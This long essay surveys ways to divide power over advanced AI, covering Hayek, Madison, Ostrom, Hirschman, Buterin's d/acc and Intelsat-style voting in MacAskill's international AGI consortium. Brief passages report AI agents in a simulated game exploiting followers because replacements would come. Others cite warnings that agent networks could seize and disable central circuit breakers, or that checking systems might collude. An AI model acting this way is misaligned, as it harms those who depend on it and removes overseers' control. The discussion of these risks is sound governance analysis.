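A world could have many AI systems in one sense but not in others. If Washington and Beijing each ran the only project in their country, an American who disliked the American project would have no other American developer to turn to. A billion people could each have a personal assistant, but if all the assistants ran on one company's model, that company would decide the model's values and when to withdraw it.

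Aristotle classified governments by how many people rule and whether they rule for the common good. In *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, Inoue applies this scheme to AI and classes rivalry between states or companies as rule by a few, who will probably serve themselves because competition gives them little reason to consider anyone else. Inoue is more hopeful about an "ecosystem" in which people, companies and AI systems all depend on one another, which counts as rule by many. But Inoue's definition of the ecosystem includes this mutual dependence, so the hope is justified only while the most powerful members still need the rest.

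### Dispersed knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners fail because nobody can gather the facts they need. A shipping agent who fills half-empty steamers knows which ship has room this week, but that knowledge would be out of date by the time it reached a ministry. Prices let people act on facts they have never learned. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and manufacturers worldwide use less of it without having to know why.

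In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) compare the leading AI laboratories to Soviet planners. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in a single year, and OpenAI had about 150 employees. The researchers estimate that this was roughly as much per employee as the Soviet Union invested in 1975 per employee of Gosplan, its state planning agency. They argue that such a small group cannot know local conditions, so it pursues the few things it can measure, as social media companies did when they maximised clicks. They would move money from general AI to "digital plurality", meaning many different tools that help people cooperate and set their own goals. Their examples include Wikipedia and Taiwan's digital democracy project.

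The comparison with Gosplan is only partly fair. Gosplan told factories what to make, whereas an AI company sells a general model and leaves its customers to find uses for it. Hayek's argument is a good reason to let people on the spot decide how to use AI, but it has much less bearing on how many companies should train the models. An electricity monopoly can supply a million businesses that each act on local knowledge. The paper's claim that the pursuit of general AI was unproductive is also much less plausible now that general models do a great deal of skilled work.

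A newer version of the argument concerns how AGI will arise. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of AI agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. In their example, one agent receives a request for a financial report. It asks a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse the trends, and then writes up the results. They expect such networks to grow because frontier models cost too much for most tasks and businesses will buy cheaper specialists instead.

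If Tomašev and colleagues are right, AGI may arrive without any developer deciding to build it, and a regulator that licenses large training runs could miss it. They would instead watch for networks that regularly solve problems none of their members can solve alone.

However, a network of many agents could have a single owner. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the agents may be copies of one underlying model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how groups of AGI agents might together become superintelligent, and allows for both central coordination and markets. One of its examples is a fully automated corporation, whose thousands of agents could all answer to the same board.

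Hayek's argument therefore supports AI held by every person, and it supports rival companies to the extent that nobody knows in advance which products or safety methods will work. It gives little support to rival states, since each of them could be a central planner. AI might weaken the argument by collecting facts that no ministry could collect in 1945, but a planner with an AI assistant in every office would still have to learn what people want, and people often discover what they want only by comparing real alternatives.

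### Rival powers

James Madison made two arguments for dividing power while urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. *Federalist* No. 10 (1787) is about factions, groups whose aims conflict with other people's rights or with the public good. Madison thought that a free country could not prevent factions, but that a large republic would contain so many that a majority would rarely share an unjust aim. *Federalist* No. 51 (1788) is about the branches of government. Madison wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition," meaning that each branch should have the legal means to resist the others, and its officials should have personal reasons to use them.

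In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) cite No. 51 and argue that governments should have their own AI systems to check the ones companies use. A labour department's AI might audit a firm's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might review the risk assessments of an AI in the executive branch. Without such systems, they warn, the Securities and Exchange Commission will have to rely on business graduates with spreadsheets to catch colluding AI trading platforms. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, public AI systems would raise the government's *E*, its chance of knowing enough to use the authority it has.

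Evans and colleagues also think that a single dominant superintelligence is very unlikely, because intelligence has always been social. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 simulate arguments between several points of view, and that this makes them more accurate. The finding may be a good reason to build AI systems that argue, but it isn't evidence that power over AI will be divided, because the whole debate takes place inside one model, which one company can own.

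The engineer Eric Drexler would also have AI systems check one another. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform limited tasks, including developing new services. Drexler argues that these could do everything people want from a single self-improving agent. A developer who needed a complex design could get proposals from several independent systems, then have other systems look for flaws. Drexler thinks such checks could work even on superintelligent systems, provided the systems differed enough to make collusion difficult. He also warns that the same services could help people commit crimes or build a dangerous agent.

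Drexler's checks could work without rival owners. He says automated AI research is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation, so a single public authority could use competing AI systems to test one another.

Rival AI companies have few of the powers that Madison thought branches of government needed to check each other. A president can veto a bill and Congress can refuse to fund a war, but Google cannot stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Competitors do have a reason to expose each other's mistakes, though they also share an interest in light regulation. Madison also did not rely on rivalry alone. He called the government's dependence on the people the "primary control" and treated checks such as rivalry as "auxiliary precautions". He thought the majority could defeat a smaller faction by outvoting it. An AI company is such a faction, but the public can outvote it only through a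 law that gives some public body power over its decisions.

States can resist one another more effectively because they have armies and could have their own frontier AI. This protects a government from foreign domination, but it does not protect citizens from their own government unless they can leave or foreigners help them.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, propose a federal arrangement in which AI systems join people, states and enterprises in checking one another. They argue that some advanced AI systems already act as centres of power, because they screen job applicants, approve loans and decide what information people see. Madison could take the ambitions of senators and presidents for granted and set them against each other, but developers cannot be sure what an AI system's ambitions are, which makes it harder to build an institution around them.

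### Defensive acceleration

Rivals can restrain each other only if none of them can easily destroy the rest. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, therefore wants to speed up the technologies that favour defence over attack. He calls this "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). His examples include air filtration and fast vaccine development against pandemics, software with mathematically proven security, and tools that help people judge what they read online. Buterin prefers defences that people can use without a central protector. He points to Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade and helped a decentralised political system survive.

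This is the most important argument for giving powerful AI to every person, because it deals with the most obvious objection. Giving such AI to eight billion people would be disastrous if a lone attacker could use it to make a pathogen that nobody can stop, but it might be tolerable if clean indoor air and quick vaccines would contain the outbreak. The case depends on whether the defences are ready before the weapons, and no one can promise that for biology.

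Buterin's follow-up essay, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), has a plan for what to do if they don't. He would begin with legal liability for users, deployers and developers, and perhaps for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, who would then have a reason to secure it. If that seemed insufficient, industrial AI chips could require weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. Withholding the signatures could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Buterin is a leading advocate of decentralisation, but he accepts this central control as long as the signatures work for every chip or for none, so that the bodies cannot use them to favour one country.

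### Overlapping authorities

In 1961, American reformers wanted to merge the many cities, counties and special districts that governed each large urban area. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren disagreed in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*. They called these areas "polycentric", meaning they had many formally independent decision-making centres, and argued that different services need different scales. A neighbourhood can run a playground, but controlling smog requires a body that covers the whole region. A small city could also buy services from a larger government, as Lakewood in California bought policing from Los Angeles County.

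Elinor Ostrom later tested these ideas. In studies of American police forces in the 1970s, she and her colleagues found that small departments generally served their neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, although crime laboratories benefited from a larger scale. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined communities that managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the common pasture than they could feed over the winter. The villagers could easily count cows, and they fined people who broke the rule. Successful arrangements for large resources had several layers, with local groups inside regional ones.

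For AI, this would mean giving each decision to a body whose jurisdiction roughly matches the group the decision affects. A school could decide how its AI tutor talks to pupils, a country could regulate hiring algorithms, and an international body could deal with models that might help cause a pandemic. These bodies would have overlapping authority over the same system, whereas competing companies in a market each control their own. The United States already has overlapping bodies that deal with AI, but none of them can refuse a training run, so they give the public very little say over that decision.

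Ostrom's cases also had features that frontier AI lacks. The villagers of Törbel knew each other, and an extra cow did limited damage. One principle she found in lasting arrangements was that penalties start small and grow with repeated offences. This is sensible when a community can survive the first offence, but it may not survive one involving a model that can help make a pathogen.

A polycentric system may also need some central controls. Tomašev and colleagues propose putting AI agents in a controlled market, with a central registry linking each agent to a legal owner and automatic "circuit breakers" to halt dangerous activity. They warn that powerful people, or the network of agents itself, might take over these controls and disable them or use them as a weapon.

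### The right to leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people can respond to a bad product or a bad government by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. He began from a case where exit had not improved the service. Nigeria's railways remained poor even though lorries were taking their business. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries and stopped complaining, and losing them did the railway little harm because the state covered its losses.

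The possibility of exit restrains a leader only when losing a member would leave the leader worse off. In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) work out what this implies for group size. In their model, a leader and followers share a fixed cost equally. They set the cost at 1 per round and each follower's additional loss from giving up control at 0.6. With these numbers, people gain from joining only if the group has at least three members.

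The leader can exploit a follower by taking 0.4 from him in each of the five rounds before he can leave. If the follower then leaves for good, everyone who remains pays a larger share of the cost. The leader's share rises from a third to a half in a group of three, but only from 1/30 to 1/29 in a group of 30. Allowing for a 1% chance that the game ends after each round, the leader gains about 1.96 from exploiting one follower, and his later costs rise by about 2.26 in a group of seven or 1.70 in a group of eight. The threat of one follower leaving therefore protects followers only in groups of up to seven, so 30 people would need to split into at least five groups to be protected.

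Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then had 30 GPT-6 Luna agents play the game. Exploited agents always found out and always left. Across ten simulations, at least two groups of the right size existed at the same time in 117 of 200 periods, so the agents did form several centres. But after the opening period, leaders were still exploiting followers 42% of the time when the agents had started out separately and 53% when they had started in one group. Leaders took 92% of the gains from cooperation when the agents had started separately. When the agents had started in one group, leaders took more than the total gains, leaving followers worse off than if they had stayed alone.

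Exit failed because leaders could replace the followers they lost. When the researchers gave the same decisions to a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, it chose to exploit 42% of the time, compared with 32% for Luna, and most of its explanations mentioned that replacements would come. The behaviour of AI agents in an artificial game is weak evidence about companies. But Hirschman described the same problem among human customers: several firms selling equally bad products may exchange unhappy customers, so none of them has a reason to improve.

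*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) proposes linking personal AI agents on people's own devices directly to one another, with less reliance on a central platform. Users could then leave a platform more easily because they would keep their agent. They would still depend on whoever trained the underlying model, unless they had a copy of the weights.

### Why competition does not give citizens a say

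Competition is valuable because it lets customers switch to another assistant if one becomes unreliable or too expensive. But citizens are not always customers, and many important decisions about AI are not about products.

Suppose an employer wants AI to monitor its staff. Rival AI companies will compete to sell it cheaper and more thorough monitoring, and the staff can't refuse to buy it because they aren't the customers. In *Harms of AI*, Acemoglu (2021) argues that firms and governments have been developing AI in ways that empower them against workers and citizens. He thinks promoting competition may not be enough to contain the harm, and regulation may have to redirect research.

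Customers' influence also depends on how much they spend, so a defence ministry with a billion-dollar contract has more influence than a million people who use a free chatbot. When someone cancels a subscription, the company may not know whether the reason was the price or an objection to its military work. Most importantly, nobody can exit from effects that reach everyone. A person who refuses to use any AI can still be infected by a pathogen that someone else's AI helped to design. Hirschman made this point about public goods and public harms, concluding that people who cannot escape the results have a strong reason to use their voice. For AI, that would require laws, elections or seats on a board. Bostrom's version of OGI with several companies would at least let more people buy votes, though people with more money could still buy more of them.

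The right to leave supports having rival companies when the harm falls on customers who can switch, and rival states for people who can emigrate. It supports none of the three arrangements when harms cross borders.

### Lasting moral disagreement

Yudkowsky proposed having an AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had grown closer together. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, doubt that people would agree even then. They call the belief that people would agree the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and say AI researchers often rely on it without noticing. People disagree, for example, about whether fairness means equal shares, help for those in need or rewards for effort, and more education or time to think does not seem to end these disagreements.

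Leibo and colleagues conclude that societies hold together through courts, legislatures and habits of compromise, which let people live with rules they dislike. They argue that AI developers should therefore ask how people with different values can live together, rather than look for one set of values to put into every system. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant would be out of place in technical support, even if the same model runs both, so a system that has to be acceptable everywhere will be bland. They would let communities shape the AI they use, and divide decisions about its behaviour among users, app developers, platforms and regulators.

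Yudkowsky has a partial answer, because his AI would do little if people's extrapolated wishes agreed on little. Disagreement would then make his scheme less useful but not necessarily oppressive. But people would have to trust the AI's finding that they really agreed, and Leibo and colleagues worry that whoever searches for a single correct set of values will dismiss people who don't fit it.

Leibo and colleagues go further than their conclusion requires by declining to assume that people would come to agree even on questions of fact. Communities can reasonably have different rules about humour or religion, but local custom does not affect whether a model's instructions would produce a working pathogen. A community that gets this wrong endangers its neighbours. Leibo and colleagues do accept that communities must respect "broader societal constraints", and they recognise that any plan to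 prevent extinction needs cooperation from people who disagree about its burdens and may each hope that others will bear them.

This argument is strongest for AI held by individuals and communities. It gives some support to rival states, since countries have different laws and traditions, but it is weak for rival companies if they all write similar rules for their models. One company could also serve many communities by letting each adjust the same model, although the company would decide how much they could change.

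### Who would decide what

The proposals differ in what they leave to governments, companies and users.

| Proposal | Governments | Companies | Users and communities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siddarth and colleagues | Fund a wide range of research and protect human rights | Build tools that complement human work | Set the goals of the technology together |
| Drexler | Could centralise AI research or leave it dispersed | Develop services and have independent systems test them | Choose the tasks and give feedback |
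| Buterin | Set liability rules and, in an emergency, support an international pause | Choose what to build, at their own legal risk | Run their own AI and their own defences |
| Leibo and colleagues | Set the outer limits | Set standards for each app or platform | Shape how AI behaves in their own setting |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Assign liability and prevent monopolies of agents or computing power | Offer agents that meet safety standards | Direct the agents and check their work |
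| Evans and colleagues | Run public AI systems that audit private ones | Submit to those audits and run checks of their own | Work with AI in changing groups |

The proposals address training least. Siddarth and colleagues would direct money away from general AI, and Buterin's pause would stop large training runs along with everything else. The other proposals mostly assume that powerful models will exist and focus on who should govern their use. Companies would therefore still decide what to train, which determines how dangerous the next model can be, unless a government took that decision from them.

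Most of these proposals also need some common authority to enforce rights, assign liability or shut down dangerous agents. Their supporters therefore have more in common than it may seem with people who want one licensing body and several developers. The two groups still disagree about how much that body should be able to forbid.

### Europe's divided states

Early modern Europe is the best historical test of the case for rival powers. After the western Roman Empire fell in the fifth century, no empire again ruled most of Europe's people for long, whereas China reunified repeatedly. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that this failure to rebuild the empire made modern economic growth possible. Rulers had to compete with their neighbours and bargain with nobles, towns and churches at home. One ruler's bad decision did not bind the whole continent. When Portugal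 turned down Christopher Columbus's plan to sail west, he could take it to Spain. When the Chinese court ended Admiral Zheng He's voyages in the 1430s, its shipbuilders had no rival emperor to approach.

In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr emphasises that unorthodox thinkers could find refuge abroad. The Roman Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633 and banned his works, but a Dutch printer published his next major book in Leiden five years later. Hobbes benefited too, even though he argued for an undivided sovereign in *Leviathan*. He wrote the book as an exile in Paris and returned to England after it offended people there.

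Mokyr credits Europe's inventiveness to both its political division and its "Republic of Letters", a community of scholars who exchanged findings across borders by post and in print. A thinker could escape a local ruler and still reach readers all over the continent. Scholars gained their reputations by making discoveries public. AI companies compete, but they keep many of their best methods secret, so they lack much of the open exchange that Mokyr thinks helped make Europe inventive.

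Competition among European states brought almost constant war. According to the sociologist Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the great powers were at war in 95% of the years of the sixteenth century and 94% of those of the seventeenth. The Thirty Years' War alone may have killed a fifth of the people in the Holy Roman Empire. Competition also drove European states to conquer and enslave people elsewhere. Rivalry among the powerful left Columbus free to look for another sponsor, but it did nothing for people who had no say in their bargains, including those he reached.

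The analogy with AI is weak in several ways. Tilly counts about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500, while only a few companies and countries can build frontier AI. Europe's rivals usually had years or decades to copy a new weapon or method of government, but in an intelligence explosion the leader might get too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Competition also reduced Europe's political units to about 25 states by 1900, so it is doubtful that a large number of AI developers would stay large.

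Exit also worked in Europe because rulers needed people. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France in 1685, the ruler of Brandenburg-Prussia invited the refugees to settle in his lands because he wanted their skills and taxes. A government whose AI does most of the work would have less reason to attract people or keep them content.

Refuge could become dangerous. Borders protected Galileo's book from the Inquisition, but they would also protect a developer who moved abroad to train a model that the home government considered unsafe. If that developer were reckless, the country that took them in might endanger everyone, whereas a seventeenth-century country that sheltered a reckless thinker put few people at risk beyond its borders.

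## A consortium of states that vote by investment

If several governments are to direct one AI project together, as Belfield suggests, they need a rule for dividing the votes. One option is to give each government votes in proportion to its investment. Intelsat, which states jointly owned from 1964, used this rule and built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. William MacAskill has based a detailed AGI plan on it.

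### How Intelsat began

In the early 1960s, the United States could have built a satellite network alone. It was well ahead in the technology, and Comsat, a private company that Congress set up in 1962, raised $200 million when it first sold shares. European governments considered threatening to build a rival network but realised that they couldn't.

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill and Hadshar explain why Washington brought them in anyway. The Soviet Union was winning the space race, and American officials wanted a quick victory that would also impress developing countries. A network owned by many countries would do this better than one the United States had imposed. The main alternative was a system run by the telephone company AT&T, which had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. The United States also needed some cooperation, because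 a satellite cannot connect a call to a country without a ground station.

American officials kept the first negotiations small by leaving out the United Nations and the developing countries, which they expected to demand one vote per country. *International Governance, Organizational Standards, and the First Global Satellite Communication System* (Slotten, 2015) cites cabinet minutes showing that the British government had a different model in mind, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where votes depend mainly on money. Fifteen countries signed an interim agreement on 20 August 1964. It took legal effect at once for eleven of them, including Vatican City, according to Via Satellite's *SSPI Timeline* (2010).

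Britain later published the text as the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member paid a fixed percentage of the cost, owned the same percentage of the satellites and had the same percentage of the votes. The members expected to spend $200 million, so Britain's 8.4% share would cost it about $17 million. France and West Germany had 6.1% each.

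The treaty's annex gave the United States a 61.0% share (MacAskill and Hadshar give 60.1%). The negotiators based the shares on telephone traffic and counted American calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico, which raised the American share. Countries that joined later could take at most 17% in total, and the existing members' shares would shrink in proportion. The American share therefore could not fall below 50.6% (83% of 61.0%).

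A committee of the larger shareholders governed the system and tried to reach unanimous decisions. If that failed, a simple majority was enough for routine matters, so the United States could win those votes alone. Fourteen other kinds of decision, including the choice of satellites, the budget, launches and large contracts, needed votes totaling at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share, which at first meant 73.5%. The United States could block any of these decisions, since the other members held only 39% in total, but it could not pass one without support from others.

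The United States had insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight to the Europeans. Those three together held exactly 8.5% of the vote, so another 4 points had to come from Europe. If the committee was still deadlocked after 60 days, the required margin fell to 8.5 points for the most urgent decisions about building the first network. The United States could then go ahead with just those three allies, so European countries acting together could delay these decisions but not stop them. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

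Comsat cast the American votes and also managed the system. In Fama and Jensen's terms, the same company proposed budgets and satellite designs, carried out the decisions, and held most of the votes when the committee ratified them.

### How the United States lost its majority

European governments accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, which would give Europe more bargaining power when the members negotiated a permanent agreement. The interim treaty required the committee to recommend permanent arrangements by the start of 1969, and the members aimed to have them in force a year later.

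Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. Negotiations for a permanent agreement opened in February 1969, but the agreement did not take effect until February 1973, three years late. The interim rules stayed in force until then, which kept the American majority in place.

Under the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization “INTELSAT”* (1971), votes on the board of governors still depended on investment, and each member's investment now depended on how much it used the system. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and any excess was divided equally among the other governors.

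The board could also pass an important decision in two ways. Four or more governors could approve it if they held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors could approve it however many votes they held. The second rule ended the American veto. On a 20-member board, 17 governors could overrule the United States and two allies, even if those three held half the votes. Comsat also lost its position as manager, after a transition that lasted until 1979.

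A dominant country gave up control as it had promised years earlier, which is encouraging for anyone who wants an interim AGI agreement. But MacAskill and Hadshar point out that the United States cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of satellites that could serve developing countries, and had already made them. Early decisions might matter even more for AGI, because the first system's values and who controls it could shape everything that follows. Allies with little influence over those decisions might have nothing left to negotiate about later.

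The balance of power might also shift toward the United States. Europe was able to wait because its technology was catching up, but after an intelligence explosion, the American lead might be much larger than when the allies signed.

### Rivals and privatisation

Intelsat's founders wanted a single global system. The permanent agreement kept that aim but included a procedure for members who wanted to set up separate networks. American officials had resisted this. A declassified memo in the US National Archives argues that allowing regional systems outside Intelsat would help the Soviet Union attract countries to its planned network, Intersputnik.

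The Soviet Union launched Intersputnik in 1971, but it stayed small. Most Soviet long-distance calls were domestic, so Moscow had little use for an international system. *INTELSAT* (Levy, 1975) argues that as people learned what satellites could do, a single agency could no longer accommodate all the political interests involved. Intelsat's serious competition came from the domestic systems that countries built in the 1970s, the regional ones they built in the 1980s, and the undersea fibre-optic cables that took much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s.

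By 2000 Intelsat owned only 19 of the more than 200 commercial communications satellites in geostationary orbit, where satellites stay above the same point on the equator. *Communication Breakdown?* (Katkin, 2005) describes Intelsat's privatisation, which the US Congress required in a law passed in 2000. The process began in July 2001, and private investors bought the satellites in 2005 for $5 billion. Some developing countries feared that the new owners would drop them as customers, or that the US government would use the company to enforce its trade sanctions. The members therefore kept a small intergovernmental body, ITSO, which has no satellites but monitors the company's public service obligations. ITSO now has 149 member states.

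Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. That might be long enough for an AGI project meant to get through a dangerous period, after which others could build such systems more safely. But one reader of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* objected that a project with many member countries would find it hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading. A country that wanted its own satellites had to build them and find a rocket to launch them, whereas a spy could copy a finished AI model by obtaining its weights.

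### Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill set out his own version in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He tentatively proposes that a coalition run a single project, so that no one country ends up controlling superintelligence. He has become more hesitant since first writing the note, because he now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly mild and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to solve alignment.

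The plan has nine founding members. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of the best chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join. Taiwan could buy shares later under the name "Chinese Taipei", which it uses at the World Trade Organization.

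Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty limits each outside training run to 10<sup>27</sup> calculations. A member could exceed this limit only with the project's approval, and inspectors would check that the new model was not learning to automate AI research. The project could change the limit as algorithms improved.

The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and would own the models they made. MacAskill wants it to pay for training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, so that it would be far enough ahead to pause.

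Countries that stayed out would still have reasons to cooperate. A non-member would be "in good standing" if it did not train frontier AI models without permission and did not attack members. It would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, a share of the profits, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade with members.

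MacAskill divides the equity as follows:

- 52% for the United States
- 15% for the other eight founders together
- 10% for all countries in good standing, half of it in equal parts and half by population
- 23% for sale in stages to other countries, companies and individuals

Only countries could vote, and a country would need more than 1% of the investment to have a seat on the board.

### Counting the votes

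Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would always have. The holders of the other 48% of the votes could argue with it but never outvote it.

Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include which company builds the AI, limits on the values its developers give it, when to deploy a model or release its weights, who may join, and changes to the treaty. The United States could block any of them because the others would never have two-thirds of the votes. Any four of the other founders could also block them, even if they had very few shares between them.

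The other restraints on the United States depend on who buys the 23%. MacAskill puts the American share of the votes at 52%, which is correct only if every share carries a vote. Shares that companies buy carry none, so the more they buy, the further the American share of the votes rises above 52%.

The draft treaty also leaves unclear whether the 10% for countries in good standing carries votes. It ties votes to equity and denies them only to companies and individuals, which suggests that the 10% does carry votes. But it lists influence over decisions as a benefit that only members receive. The table shows both readings.

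| Who holds the 23% | Does the 10% carry votes? | Equity that votes | US share of votes | Extra equity the US needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, or nobody yet | No | 67% | 77.6% | None |
| Companies, or nobody yet | Yes | 77% | 67.5% | None |
| Other countries | No | 90% | 57.8% | 8 points |
| Other countries | Yes | 100% | 52% | 14.7 points |

In the first two rows, the United States has two-thirds of the votes by itself, and only the count of founders keeps it from deciding alone. One of those rows would describe the project at its start, before anyone had bought any of the 23%. At that stage, the project would choose a company to build the AI and set the first limits on the AI's values.

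The requirement that the founders separately agree is therefore essential, but it appears only in MacAskill's description of the plan. The draft treaty at the end of his note omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. If governments signed that text, the United States could at first make every decision alone, including amending the treaty. This looks like an oversight in a rough draft, and the drafters could easily correct it by adding the requirement or by capping the American vote, as Intelsat's members did in 1971.

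In the last row, the United States and all eight other founders together have 67%, which is barely enough. If one founder with an average share voted no, the rest would need support from countries outside the founding group.

It is harder to settle what counts as a major decision. The list does not include starting a training run or deciding its size. A general policy on when it is safe to build more capable models would need two-thirds of the votes, and that policy might restrict training, but decisions within it would need only a simple majority. Military use is not listed either, so allies could prevent it only if it counted as deployment. Anything the drafters forgot would also go to a simple majority, so the United States would have residual control of the project.

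Intelsat's first members had more power over development than the founding members in MacAskill's AGI plan would. In 1964, the United States needed allied votes to approve the budget, choose the type of satellite or launch one. Under MacAskill's plan, allies would have a formal say over what happens to a finished model but very little over whether to build it.

### The American veto at the IMF

The IMF, which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives each member a small number of basic votes and many more according to its quota, the amount it pays in. The United States has the most votes but far less than a majority, so it needs other members' votes to pass anything.

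The United States can still block the most important changes at the IMF by itself. Amending the IMF's charter takes 85% of the votes, and the United States had 16.7% in 2009, according to Common Dreams' *IMF Voting Shares* (2009), so the other members' combined 83.3% was not enough. The United States can also use this veto to block changes to the distribution of votes. In 2010 the IMF's members approved a reform that moved votes towards emerging economies, but it took effect only in January 2016, after the US Congress agreed to it.

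The same thing could happen to an AGI consortium. MacAskill's treaty would be temporary, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But the United States could refuse any new terms, and the draft does not specify what would happen if the deadline passed without an agreement. If the old rules continued, as they did at Intelsat, the United States would have little reason to hurry.

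The IMF's 24 executive directors usually decide by consensus and seldom vote, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMF and World Bank decision-making and governance* (2020). Consensus may give small members more influence than their votes alone would, since it can be worth making concessions to win their agreement. However, the directors all know who would win a vote. Two directors together represent 46 countries in sub-Saharan Africa, so most of those governments have nobody of their own on the board.

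Hadshar's *Lit review of some international organisations* notes that developing countries opposed weighted voting in the 1960s and 1970s. An AGI consortium that used it would probably revive that dispute.

### Why the United States might join

An American government that could build AGI alone would need a reason to accept even these limits, and MacAskill offers several. Allies would share the cost, and he expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Foreign researchers and some of the best American ones might refuse to help one country dominate the world but agree to work for a coalition. The project would also get priority access to the most advanced chips.

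Allies could make threats too. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands could withhold them. Other countries could close their markets to American AI or start their own project, as European countries did when they created Airbus to compete with Boeing. MacAskill also mentions cyberattacks and war. He admits that such threats seem unlikely today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed that another country's AGI might soon leave them powerless. He adds that the threats would not have to be very credible, because the plan would require so little of the United States.

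Allies have more leverage than they had over satellites, when the United States needed none of their technology. But MacAskill and Hadshar note that allies could lose this leverage once the United States owns enough chips to develop AGI or learns to make them at home. Allies who want a share of control therefore have a reason to negotiate early, before most American politicians think an intelligence explosion is possible. But MacAskill thinks an agreement is more likely once those politicians take the possibility seriously. There may be only a short time when the United States is worried enough to sign and still needs its allies' technology.

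### Outsiders, China and delay

The nine founders have less than a tenth of the world's population. If 190 countries qualified for the reserved 10%, one with 10 million people would receive about 0.03% of the equity. That would give it some income, but it would need 1% for a seat on the board.

MacAskill agrees that this is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that the project cannot succeed without the United States, which would probably refuse to accept less influence, so the realistic alternative is for one country to make all the decisions. This is a reasonable argument for the American 52%, but a weaker one for keeping India or Brazil out of the founding group, since adding founders need not reduce the American share. MacAskill chose the other founders because they already share secrets with the United States or have power over the chip supply,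 and he kept the group small because small groups reach agreement faster.

China has more reason than most states to object. MacAskill assumes the United States would not accept China as a founder, though he would encourage China to buy shares. Even if China bought the whole 23%, it could not block a major decision without allies. In return, it would have to give up its own frontier training while a project with an American majority built superintelligence. If it refused, it would lose access to AI-related trade.

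MacAskill's answer is the package of benefits for countries in good standing, but China would have no way to enforce those promises after the project had pulled far ahead. China also has reason to fear the large lead that gives the project time to be careful. Intelsat's example is little reassurance, because the Soviet Union could stay out of a telephone network without risking its survival.

Many governments may also decide more slowly than one, and a slow project could fall behind its competitors or mishandle an emergency. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) replies that foreign governments would influence only a few decisions and the United States would run the project from day to day. That would keep the project fast, but only by leaving allies out of most decisions. If allies also had a vote on each training run, they could restrain the United States much more,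 but they could also delay an urgent change of plan.

Setting up the project could also take time. Intelsat's founders needed only two years to get from the American law of 1962 to the interim agreement, partly because the Europeans had little to bargain with. Today's allies could hold out for better terms, and American companies would keep training new models in the meantime.

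## Companies open to investors and public funds

Under open global investment (OGI), companies build AGI, and people and governments around the world buy shares in them. Its main practical attraction is that companies can sell shares to foreigners under existing laws, while a consortium of states has to wait for a treaty. OGI would also let a Norwegian pension fund, a charity or a Brazilian dentist vote as well as governments, whereas only countries could vote in MacAskill's consortium.

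### How OGI would work

Bostrom would encourage even rivals of the United States to buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Ideally, charities and other organisations that aim to benefit all of humanity would own a significant part.

Investors would hesitate if they expected a government to take the company once it became valuable. The host government, probably the United States, would therefore promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreign investors to sell their shares. The company could also put many of its data centres abroad, so that no single government could seize everything.

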